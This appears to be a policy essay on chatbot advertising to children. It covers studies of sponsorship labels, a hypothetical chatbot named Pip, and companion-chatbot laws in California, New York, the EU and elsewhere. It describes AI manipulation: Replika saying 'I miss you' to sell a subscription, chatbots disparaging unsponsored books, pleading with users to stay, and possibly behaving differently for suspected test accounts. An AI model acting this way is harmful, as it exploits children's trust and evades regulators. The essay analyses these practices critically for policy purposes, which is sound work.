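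A single word such as "Sponsored" leaves even more for a child to work out. A plain statement of what the chatbot is for might suit children better. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children already judged a chatbot partly by whether it did what it was supposed to do, and explanations helped them understand why it had given a certain answer. That study was about trusting answers, though, and resisting a sales pitch may be harder.

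Hoek and colleagues cite two earlier findings that pose problems for labelling advertising in chatbots. In one experiment, children who saw a visual warning before a film clip understood the advertising better than children who heard a spoken one. A talking toy without a screen can only give a spoken warning. Notices also seem to work better before a promotion than during it, but a chatbot may not select a product to mention until the child says something that prompts it.

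### Does a label bring persuasion knowledge to mind?

Broadcasters often mark a commercial break with a bumper, a short animation between the programme and the advertisements. Bumpers may do little for the youngest viewers. Kunkel's Flintstones experiment included an announcement of the break, yet most of the four- and five-year-olds failed to distinguish the commercial from the story when they retold it.

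Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, tried adding a warning to the bumper. They showed 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10 part of a popular series, then the channel's bumper, which features a monster called Olec, and then commercials for a bank, Nutella and a toilet cleaner. One group saw the usual bumper. Olec warned the other children, in text and aloud, either that commercials "want you to like and buy their products" or that commercials are not always fair and sometimes say things that are untrue. Half of the warned children also saw Olec in the corner of the screen with a red flag during each commercial, as a reminder.

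The warning about liking and buying had no measurable effect. Children who heard it were no more aware of selling or persuasive intent, perhaps because most were already fairly aware of selling intent (an average of 3.3 out of 4 without any warning). The warning about untruths made children more sceptical of the Nutella commercial, with an average of about 2.8 out of 4 instead of 2.2. The red flag made no difference.

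A comparison of all five groups found no reliable difference in how much the children wanted Nutella. A second analysis, which pooled the groups by type of warning, found that children who heard about untruths wanted Nutella less than those who heard no warning, by 0.46 standard deviations. About half of that difference was associated with their greater scepticism. This doesn't prove that scepticism reduced the desire, because a child who doesn't care for Nutella may also be readier to call its commercial dishonest. Also, only minutes before the children answered questions about whether the commercial was lying, Olec had told them that commercials sometimes lie.

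Even if the second warning works, it would be a poor fit for a chatbot. The chatbots in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues seldom made anything up, and a child who had learned to listen for lies might conclude that advice like theirs was honest.

Hoek and colleagues also tested persuasion knowledge indirectly, because asking children about advertising can remind them of it. After the vlog, the children sorted words such as "buy" and "weather" into advertising and news. A child who has advertising in mind should sort the advertising words faster and more accurately. The notice made no difference to the results of this test or of a questionnaire, among younger or older children. But the pizza chain was so prominent in the vlog that most children had probably recognised the advertising anyway. The average recognition score was 4.9 out of 6 with the notice and 4.7 without it. We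 therefore can't learn much from the experiment about promotion that is hard to spot.

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, used a less obvious promotion and a far larger sample. They showed 3,149 Taiwanese pupils aged 15 to 18 a social media post about friends sharing alcohol-free Heineken at a birthday party. Without a notice, 65% recognised the post as an advertisement. The share was 69% with hashtags at the end of the post, and 80% when an opening sentence also named the sponsor. The fuller notice slightly improved pupils' understanding of why the post existed, from 2.47 to 2.59 on a four-point scale, but did not make them more critical of it.

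### Recognising the advertisement and wanting the product anyway

The fuller notice did not reduce the Taiwanese pupils' intention to buy the drink, which averaged 1.99 out of 4 with the notice and 1.96 without. The Fanta labels did not change Dutch pupils' intention to buy either. Among the older pupils, the shorter label lowered liking for Fanta indirectly, by making them more critical, but only by about 0.04 points on a six-point scale. Hoek and colleagues found no effect on liking for the pizza chain.

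An advertising notice may have led children to eat more of the snack being advertised. *The effect of influencer marketing of food and a “protective” advertising disclosure* (Coates, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) measured what children ate after watching a YouTube video. According to a review, *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?*, 151 children aged 9 to 11 watched a vlog that promoted either a non-food product or an unhealthy snack, with or without a notice about the advertising. Those who saw the snack vlog with the notice ate 41% more of the promoted snack, an increase that did not appear without the notice. Each group had only about 50 children, so I would not conclude that the notice caused the extra eating, though it could have done so by drawing attention to the snack.

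Other studies have had mixed results. Van Reijmersdal and van Dam cite an experiment in which a notice with text and a picture directly reduced how much children aged 8 to 11 wanted a product. But they also cite a study of advergames in which children aged 10 to 12 who better understood the persuasive intent were more likely to want to buy the brand.

These results make sense because a teenager who learns that Heineken paid for a post may discount the praise but still find the drink just as appealing. Affection for the person promoting a product can weaken even the discounting, as Boerman and van Reijmersdal found with children who were more attached to the YouTuber.

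### Telling adults what the chatbot is trying to do

The closest test of a label in a live conversation is the British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which found that reading a chatbot's instructions made people harder to persuade. In late July 2026, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had each participant exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot's instructions, which were the same for everyone, were to persuade with facts and evidence.

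Two of the three groups saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat and a banner throughout it. One card said only that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot. The other also said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy, quoted the start of the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
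|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

After statistical adjustment, the notice about AI changed the effect by 0.06 points compared with no notice, and the researchers ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the aim reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the notice about AI alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26).

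Of the people who saw the first notice, 98% remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. But it contained only information they already knew, and 30% of those who had seen no notice falsely remembered one.

The people who knew the aim argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They also thought less of the campaign behind it. They weren't noticeably angrier and didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no notice.

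This is the most promising result for any label so far, and all four steps seem to have worked, but it may not carry over well to children and products. The card combined several pieces of information, so nobody knows which of them mattered. The admission that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal may account for much of the effect, and a toy company that advertised openly would have no such orders to admit. A ten-year-old might skip the instructions. The researchers also point out that the effect could fade as people get used to the notice, and a child who chats every day would get used to it quickly.

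A card like this also depends on the company describing the aim truthfully. If the model learned a tactic during training, there may be no instruction to print on the card.

The notice may have worked despite the remaining 6.3 points. The chatbot offered evidence, and an adult who knows that someone is trying to persuade her may still find the evidence good. Likewise, a label is meant to let a child judge the recommendation, and she may reasonably decide that she wants the toy.

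### Why did "Sponsored" do so little?

In the bookshop experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label did not produce a statistically significant drop in how often people chose sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the way the chatbot was talking. Once the researchers explained the whole scheme, participants who had seen the labels throughout were as likely to give up their book as those who hadn't, so they had evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

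A simpler problem is that the chatbots often criticised the other books, which carried no label. A customer who discounted everything the chatbot wrote about the sponsored novel would still have read that its rival was a bit slow in the middle.

The chatbot also used almost the same tactics with the label as without it, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A television commercial can't contain this kind of response to its label, because it is finished before anyone adds the label.

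The two adult experiments differ too much to compare directly, since one involved choosing a cheap book and the other forming an opinion on a policy. But they fit the results from the younger Dutch pupils, who needed to read what the promotion was for. A notice seems more likely to work if it explains what the speaker is trying to do than if it gives a product's status.

### Figueroa's line between commerce and companionship

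A law could also keep advertising out of the conversation altogether. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues for a firm line between commercial and non-commercial conversation. It builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that each social setting has its own expectations about what information people share and for what purpose. Someone booking a flight expects the airline's chatbot to sell things, but someone who tells a companion chatbot that she feels ugly expects sympathy. If the chatbot also recommends a beauty product, the company is using a conversation about her feelings to sell her something, even if everything the chatbot says about the product is true.

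Figueroa thinks the law already draws such lines. An American statute restricts offers from a second company that appear straight after an online purchase and look like part of the checkout. In 1997 the FTC acted against Camel cigarettes' cartoon camel, which he thinks hid a sales pitch inside children's entertainment. European consumer law can treat concealed commercial intent as a misleading omission.

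He proposes that conversational interfaces stay free of advertising "embedded within dialogue or attributed to the chatbot’s persona". This wording covers labelled advertisements too, although elsewhere he condemns only undisclosed promotion. The stricter version fits his argument better, because sympathy used as a sales pitch is still a sales pitch when it is labelled. The weak results for labels also support the stricter version.

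His evidence of harm is thin. He accepts that companion chatbots had not yet fully adopted this kind of advertising, and that each small purchase matters little by itself. He is concerned about the effect of such prompts across millions of conversations. The line between advertising and the rest of the conversation is also harder to draw in a general-purpose assistant. A girl who asks for help with fractions and then asks which football boots to buy has started the commercial conversation herself. The assistant could send her to a separate shopping page, so this complicates the design of a rule more than it weakens the case for one.

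### A ten-year-old asks for help with a comic

Suppose a ten-year-old boy is drawing a comic for school and tells a chatbot called Pip that his lines keep coming out wobbly. Pip gives him the good advice to move his whole arm, not just his wrist. A company that makes drawing pens would like to advertise to him at this moment, and it could do so in at least three ways.

The first is a box below Pip's reply, headed "Advertisement", with a picture of the pens and a price. The boy has a fair chance of noticing it, since ten-year-olds found about three-quarters of the advertisements on invented web pages. Pip hasn't recommended the pens, so the boy's trust in Pip does little to sell them. He can even ask Pip whether he needs them, though he can rely on the answer only if the pen company has no influence over it. Figueroa's proposed wording would allow the box. His reasoning supports it less if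 the system chose the pens because of the wobbly lines, since he also objects to using what people confide to target advertising. Showing everyone the same advertisement would avoid that objection.

In the second version, Pip mentions the product in its reply, saying that cheap felt-tips tend to skip and these pens don't, and adds "Sponsored" in small letters. The boy reads the label after the pitch. It's also unclear how much of the reply the label covers, and the remark about cheap felt-tips may be what makes him unhappy with his own. He would have to work out that a company paid for the sentence and that Pip therefore had a reason to criticise his felt-tips. "A pen company pays us to have Pip recommend these" would be clearer, and closer to the card that worked with adults. Figueroa would forbid the sentence with or without a label, and a ban seems safer here.

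In the third version, the boy told Pip five weeks ago that his cousin had some proper drawing pens and that he wished he had some too. Now, after the advice about his arm, Pip mentions the wish and asks whether his birthday is coming up. The boy says it's in nine days and asks which pens would be good, and Pip names the set.

By this point the recommendation answers the boy's own question. The company could label the name of the pens as advertising, but the important step came two messages earlier, when the system brought up his wish. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar problem with systems that sense a user's physical state and adapt to it. A notice can make people aware of the tactic without revealing when or how the system adapted a particular reply. Telling the boy that "Pip remembers what you tell it" would not help him with this message, because the notice would be just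 as true on any other day.

Figueroa's rule would cover the remembered wish if the pen company had paid, because the promotion is in the dialogue and in Pip's voice. If nobody stood to gain, a ban on advertising should not apply to it. As with the purple dragon, the boy can't tell from the words whether it is advertising.

An inspector with access to the system might be able to check that advertising is kept apart from the conversation. Salvi and colleagues propose separating the part of a system that makes recommendations from the company's commercial aims, and having outsiders audit its instructions and behaviour. For Pip, this could mean that the model that writes to the boy receives nothing about paying advertisers, and the system that picks advertisements receives nothing he has confided. Unlike the bumpers that separate advertisements from programmes on television, this barrier would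 be invisible to the boy, and it would protect him only if somebody checked it.

### When the chatbot sells itself

In the most vivid case in Figueroa's article, the companion app Replika was selling its own subscription, not an outside advertiser's product. The researcher Claire Boine had set the app to friendship, but after only sixteen messages it wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. It then showed her a blurred, suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly.

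A rule requiring separation could deal with part of this. The company could move the subscription offer to a settings page, or to a parent's account if the user is a child. But the message "I miss you" would have to stay in the conversation or be removed, because that sales pitch is part of the product.

This is a problem for Figueroa's starting point too. He calls the companion-app business "affection as a service". If that is right, the conversation was commercial from the first message, whatever the user believed. Figueroa would presumably answer that the law should protect the user's reasonable expectations. But keeping other companies' advertisements away from Pip could strengthen a false expectation, because a boy who never sees one there has one more reason to think nobody is trying to get anything from him, even if Pip's owner earns more when he stays longer.

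The owner could disclose its interest with a notice such as "the company that makes Pip earns more when you keep chatting". Like the successful card for adults, this would at least describe an aim. None of these trials tested such a notice, on children or anyone else, and users would probably stop noticing a permanent one. It might do more good if it appeared only when the chatbot pressed the boy to stay. If he typed that he had to go to bed, and Pip replied that it was so looking forward to finding out how the comic ends, the company could show the notice under that reply, though it would be easier to have Pip say goodnight instead.

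## Which other advertising rules could govern chatbots, and what have lawmakers adopted?

Most of the older advertising rules now have a rough counterpart in chatbot laws, but these laws usually restrict how chatbots act as friends and place few limits on selling. The main exception is a California law of September 2026, which limits advertising to minors inside companion chatbots from July 2027. In October 2026, New York banned twelve chatbot features for minors, but the list doesn't mention advertising or purchases.

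### What the American states have adopted

The first laws were mainly about suicide. New York's 2025 law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025) prohibited offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, signed that October, required a similar protocol. For users the operator knew were minors, it also required a notice that they were talking to AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material.

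Ten more states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for handling suicide risk. Ten of the twelve add protections for minors, which usually include limits on sexual content, on rewards for using the chatbot more, and on encouraging emotional dependence. Nine of the laws take effect only in 2027.

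Washington's law goes further than most. According to Kopp, it bans techniques such as prompting a minor to come back for emotional support, praising her excessively to build attachment, or simulating distress when she leaves. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

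California then replaced its own rules with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator that admits minors must switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications, and must limit chatting to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest, flattering a minor more than the context warrants, or discouraging the minor from taking a break.

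Four provisions concern selling:

- the operator may not target advertising at a minor using personal information about her in the chat, or using her activity on other companies' services;
- it may show her advertising based on her age, rough location, device, and any interest in goods or services that she expresses during the session;
- it must clearly label any advertising it shows her;
- it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

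The text seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for known minors. It deletes those in SB 243, and *Adam's Law*, a law firm commentary (Eichen and Leong, 2026), explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of the new duties begin on 1 July.

Governor Hochul signed New York's new law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Eight of the twelve prohibited features concern companionship. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is alive or has feelings, claim a relationship with her, give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, flatter her, or ask unprompted about her emotions. It also may not deceive her about being a machine or use personal matters that she mentioned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. The remaining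 four prohibitions cover self-harm and drugs, secrecy and isolation, sexual content, and replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

### Do these laws cover selling?

In June 2026 Kopp wrote that American states had adopted more than a hundred AI laws, none specifically addressing AI-driven advertising. That was a fair description at the time, although Washington's ban on simulated distress already restricted one way a chatbot promotes itself. SB 1119 has since made California a clear exception. New York's law restricts selling only indirectly, by taking away some of the means of doing it.

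The two laws would restrict only some of what the chatbot could do with the girl who may want a toy dragon. Suppose that the toy company is paying and the operator knows she is a minor. In California, the chatbot would not normally remember that her brother broke the last dragon, because its memory would be off. The paid suggestion would need a label. But if she says during the chat that she would like a dragon, the operator may use that to choose an advertisement and show it to her immediately. The chatbot may also suggest that she ask her grandmother for one, as long as it doesn't present the purchase as necessary to the girl's friendship with the chatbot.

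In New York, the chatbot could not bring up the broken dragon from an earlier session or say that it loves purple too. It could still tell her that the dragon comes in purple, and the new law would not require a label.

California's advertising rules probably don't apply to a chatbot's recommendation if nobody paid for it. The act does not define advertising, so it is unclear whether the rules cover a recommendation that earns the operator a commission on each sale. The act restricts advertising in conversation, except when a user explicitly asks for a recommendation. The separate duty to label advertising has no such exception, so a paid answer to "which pens should I get?" presumably still needs a label.

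Chatbot laws may not cover some of the most openly commercial chatbots at all. Every law in the survey by Tobey and colleagues except Hawaii's has exceptions for business purposes or other narrow functions. New York's new law exempts chatbots that can only give information about a company's products. A toy company's chatbot might qualify, and could then flatter a seven-year-old for liking its toys. Legislators presumably had bank and airline chatbots in mind. A child is unlikely to become attached to one of those, but might become attached to a chatbot that speaks as a toy character.

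### Old rules and their counterparts

| Advertising rule | Nearest rule for chatbots | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on minutes of advertising (US television) | Limit on minutes of conversation (California) | The limit covers homework help as much as selling |
| Ban on host-selling (US television) | Ban on claiming a relationship or feelings (New York) | The chatbot may still sell; it may not act as a friend even when it sells nothing |
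| Ban on urging children to buy or to ask adults to buy (EU) | Bans on discouraging breaks (California) and on simulated distress (Washington) | Most urging to buy remains legal |
| Test of product, presentation and audience (Quebec) | Age assurance | A child on an adult's account loses protection |
| Ban on advertising based on profiling (EU) | Limits on memory (California, New York) | The system can still adapt within one conversation, and useful memory goes too |
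| Ban on advertising to children (Quebec) | Exclusion of minors (proposed in Congress; an option in California) | The child loses the whole product, not only the advertising |

The American television rule limits advertising time, while California limits the total time a child spends talking to a chatbot. A chatbot could therefore recommend toys for a full hour without breaking California's limit, but would break it by explaining fractions for 61 minutes. A legislature could cap the number of paid suggestions in a session, since counting advertising minutes in a chat would be impractical. California's limit also applies separately to each operator, so a child who has used up her two hours can open another company's app.

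The ban on host-selling allowed Fred Flintstone to be lovable but not to sell cereal during his own programme. New York restricts the chatbot's friendliness itself. This addresses the worry that companionship may harm minors, but it goes further than the argument from trust requires, which is only that companies not exploit the friendship. California restricts both friendliness and selling a little. It bars the chatbot from claiming a special understanding of the child but seems to allow a labelled advertisement in the chatbot's own voice, which is close to host-selling with a notice. Given how little labels have done for children so far, an outright ban on paid promotion by the character would follow the old rule more closely and still allow the chatbot to be friendly.

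The European rule against direct exhortation covers purchases of any kind, but California's rule covers only purchases framed as necessary to the relationship, so it allows "you'll love this, ask your mum". The American laws restrict pleas to stay more strongly than anything in advertising law does, but they focus on emotional appeals, and De Freitas and colleagues found that appeals to curiosity worked best on the adults they tested. A chatbot can appeal to curiosity by saying "I want to say one more thing", without simulating distress or claiming a relationship. A prosecutor in California could argue that this discourages a break, but it is hard to see which of New York's twelve features it matches.

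Limits on memory are broader than the European ban on profiling in one respect, because they apply whether or not the operator shows advertising. They also remove more functions, since a chatbot without memory can't ask about a maths test mentioned in an earlier conversation. The scope of California's version is unclear, because its definition of memory excludes information needed to "enable user preferences", and an operator might argue that a love of purple is a preference. Limits on memory also don't stop a system from adjusting to the user within a single conversation without keeping a record, which is Kopp's main objection to relying on rules about stored data.

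Quebec's ban removes advertising aimed at children but still lets them watch the cartoons, whereas excluding minors from a chatbot denies them the product itself. Newsom rejected that approach in 2025, when he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. His veto message, quoted in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, said that the state could not prepare young people for a future with widespread AI by keeping them from using it. SB 1119 nevertheless gives companies a reason to exclude minors voluntarily. According to Eichen and Leong, an operator that identifies minors and keeps them out only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. It avoids the audits, the risk assessments and most of the liability. For a small company, excluding minors may be the cheapest way to comply.

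Quebec's ban may already apply to chatbots, since it covers every medium and doesn't depend on payment. A prosecutor would still have to show that the operator intended the message to promote a product, which would be difficult if the model had only matched a toy to a child's tastes.

### Finding out who is a child

Quebec's agency can judge a toy commercial from the toy, the commercial and the audience figures, without any viewer having to prove their age. A chatbot and the way it is presented may be the same for a child and an adult, so most of the chatbot laws depend on the user's age.

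Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. JCOTS distinguishes three kinds. A user can state her birthdate, the company can estimate her age from her behaviour or face, or she can show an identity document. Asking for a birthdate is easy to get round. The other two methods involve collecting more data, including from adults.

California tries to reduce the collection by having the device ask for a user's age once. Eichen and Leong explain that a separate law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age during account setup and send apps a signal showing one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. If there is no usable signal, for example because the user opened the chatbot in a web browser, the operator needs another method. The draft regulations accept facial estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only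 whether someone is a minor. Operators can also skip the check and treat every user as a minor.

New York similarly lets operators either remove the twelve features for everybody or establish that a user is an adult. Until more detailed regulations exist, they must offer more than one method of proving age, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but need other evidence that she is an adult. They must delete the information collected for this purpose as soon as they have used it, unless another law requires them to keep it.

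Most other states require less, and their protections generally apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado requires companies to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age, and Georgia does so in some cases. A rule that depends on what a company knows gives it a reason not to find out users' ages. YouTube, similarly, used to describe itself as a service for people over 13.

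None of these methods solves the problem of shared accounts. If the girl uses her mother's tablet, the signal identifies an adult, and memory, notifications and targeted advertising are all turned back on. Kopp would instead apply the rules to any system that foreseeably targets or influences minors, whatever the company knows about a particular user. This is closer to Quebec's approach. It would work well for a cartoon dragon that chats about school, but less well for a general-purpose assistant used by many minors and far more adults. A rule for all users, such as a ban on hidden paid recommendations, would avoid the problem because it wouldn't depend on the user's age.

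### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets out the broadest principle. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to buy an unwanted plush dragon would not meet that threshold, but one that persuaded a lonely 14-year-old to spend her savings on it might. Kopp notes that the act's preamble preserves lawful commercial practices, including advertising, and that the European Commission's guidance exempts "lawful persuasion".

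The older consumer rules may therefore be more useful. The ban on direct exhortation applies beyond television, so it should cover a chatbot that advertises a toy by telling a child to ask her grandmother for it. The ban on advertising based on a minor's profile is less certain to apply. The Digital Services Act imposes it on online platforms, which it defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public.

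On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would turn the directive containing the ban on exhortation into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations. Users could switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, and companies could no longer sell minors virtual loot boxes with unknown contents, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). It is unclear whether the act would do much about conversational AI. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the matters that still need careful study. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so the text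 may change a good deal.

### Britain, Australia, China and Brazil

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other. A companion chatbot that only talks to one person can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but a friendly recommendation of a toy is not illegal. The new restrictions on advertising less healthy food may matter more, because they would presumably cover a paid mention of crisps in a chatbot's reply, regardless of who is reading.

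Australia regulates chatbots through an industry code that its online safety regulator enforces. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compare this code with the first New York and California laws and with OpenAI's own rules. They find the Australian code strong on keeping minors away from harmful content and on holding companies to account, but weaker on harmful relationships between users and chatbots. They rate OpenAI's rules as good on relationships but poor on accountability. They would prefer to add a general duty of care, which would require companies to look after users without the law having to list every risk in advance. An earlier version of SB 1119 contained a similar duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

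China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship, and would let guardians limit spending. They would also forbid companies from designing a service with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. Unusually, that last rule applies to the company's purpose rather than the chatbot's words.

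Brazil's Digital ECA bans the use of emotional analysis to target advertising at minors. This ban fits conversational AI better than most advertising rules do, because a chatbot can infer a child's mood from what she types. However, the ban would not prevent an operator from using the same analysis to keep her talking.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has several bills before it. The table gives the latest stage that reports from 2026 record for each.

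| Bill | Stage | What it would do about selling to minors |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed by the House, June 2026 | Ban targeted advertising that uses minors' data |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Approved by a Senate committee, August 2026 | Make platforms disclose what their ranking algorithms optimise; conversational AI not covered |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced in the Senate, April 2026 | Ban targeted advertising that uses minors' personal data, except marketing that responds to the latest prompt |
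| Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced in the Senate, March 2026 | Ban all advertising to minors in chatbots and limit personalisation to recent data |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Nothing specific; it would bar minors from AI companions |

The exception in the CHATBOT Act would permit much of the selling that is unique to chatbots. For example, if a girl types that she is bored with her toys, the chatbot could market a new one to her. The Youth AI Privacy Act has no such exception. It comes closest to applying Quebec's advertising ban to chatbots, and it covers everyone under 18.

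The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. Several senators had already called the House package "toothless" when the Senate committee advanced four proposals in August, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Another House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block state laws on the matters it covers. At the end of October, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

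The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their chatbots' safety, limit harm to minors and make money from users' engagement. The last question is the most relevant to persuasion. The inquiry is a study and can't impose penalties, but the FTC could use the answers to bring cases against individual companies. States have been quicker to sue. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

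### No fixed message to inspect

An official can check a television commercial by watching a recording. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so two officials who type the same words may get different answers, and both answers may differ from what a particular child saw. Regulators will probably need several kinds of evidence to check a chatbot.

The cheapest way to check a chatbot's behavior is with a test account. An official, or a program, poses as a nine-year-old, chats for a while, mentions a birthday, says goodbye and records what happens. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps similarly. If a chatbot pleads with the user to stay at one goodbye in a hundred, an investigator needs about 300 goodbyes to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

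How often a chatbot produces forbidden output also matters more under some laws than others. California requires "reasonable measures", so a prosecutor would want to show a pattern of bad replies, not just one. New York bans features that produce the forbidden output "at any point", so a single screenshot from a parent might be enough to prove a violation. This makes New York's law easier to enforce, perhaps too easy, since any large language model will occasionally flatter a user.

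Test accounts need no real child's data, but a ten-minute test will miss a tactic that appears only after months of friendship. A program could run longer tests by keeping hundreds of simulated children chatting for months. But a company could still treat suspected test accounts differently, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests.

Inspectors could read logs of real conversations to see what chatbots told children. But these logs are also the most intrusive evidence available, because a child may have confided in the chatbot about her parents' divorce or her body. Keeping them for inspectors also conflicts directly with rules that require companies to delete data. SB 1119 requires operators to preserve conversations for at least three years when they indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The danger to the child is a strong reason to keep those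 conversations, but it would be hard to justify keeping every chat about toys in the same way.

For advertising, a much smaller record might be enough. An operator could keep a ledger of which companies paid it, for which products, and how often the chatbot mentioned those products to accounts identified as belonging to minors. Inspectors could compare the ledger with results from test accounts without reading children's messages. The ledger would not cover persuasion that nobody paid for.

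For that, inspectors would have to look at what the company trained the system to do. If the company rewarded longer sessions, an auditor could find this in its training documents even if no instruction mentioned pleading. Kopp wants the law to require companies to disclose what their systems optimise, mainly for regulators and researchers, since she doesn't expect children to act on it. Disclosure doesn't reduce children's privacy, though companies will object that it exposes trade secrets. A model can also learn tactics that nobody meant to reward, so an auditor has to test its behaviour as well as read the documents.

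California's audits are a step in this direction. An independent auditor must get access to the documents it reasonably needs and must report on the operator's tests of its safeguards, though the public will see only a summary. The act does not expressly require the auditor to examine training objectives. The first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with yearly revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many companion apps.

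The possible penalties are far larger than those for most past advertising offences. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a hidden promotion reached 10,000 minors, the maximum for negligence would be $50 million. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. But a family in California can sue over financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000 per child, which rules out suits over small purchases. Enforcement will depend on public prosecutors, and JCOTS notes that state attorneys general are often short of staff and have many other consumer problems to handle.

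### Would parental controls be enough?

Critics of these laws mostly accept that chatbots can harm minors, but want narrower rules. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the think tank ITIF, proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark, and adults would not have to prove their age. Ambrose also favours better parental controls, disclosure of paid content, and safeguards for conversations about suicide. He opposes age checks for everyone, legal limits on usage time, and bans on targeted advertising, and thinks legislators have copied social media rules that don't suit chatbots.

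The proposal for a mark on the device is attractive because it collects so little data, but it protects only children whose parents know about the mark and use it. The Pew survey suggested that many American parents don't know their teenager uses chatbots. JCOTS adds that parental controls leave parents to manage different settings in many products, and people it interviewed said that some of the controls did not work well. California's defaults are a reasonable compromise because they protect children whose parents do nothing, while parents who disagree with the time limit can change it. The defaults do disadvantage a child who has a good reason to want more time but no parent willing to link an account.

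Others object that the laws are too broad. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) opposed an earlier version of New York's bill, arguing that it would in effect ban minors from useful technology, including educational tools. The final law allows companies to offer minors a plain homework helper, but it is hard to build a tutor that never says anything a prosecutor could call flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News, says that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. When a ten-year-old gets a fraction problem right, for example, a tutor should be safe saying "well done" but might not be safe saying "you're so clever." California's rule against praise that is "disproportionate to the context" is also vague, but it at least leaves room for deserved praise.

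Supporters regard the breadth as a strength. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country. Supporters can also point to companies' attempts to narrow other bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have pushed for wording that exempts some of their key products. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after the industry obtained exemptions, including for smart speakers and video games. Young children are more likely to use smart speakers or video games than a companion app.

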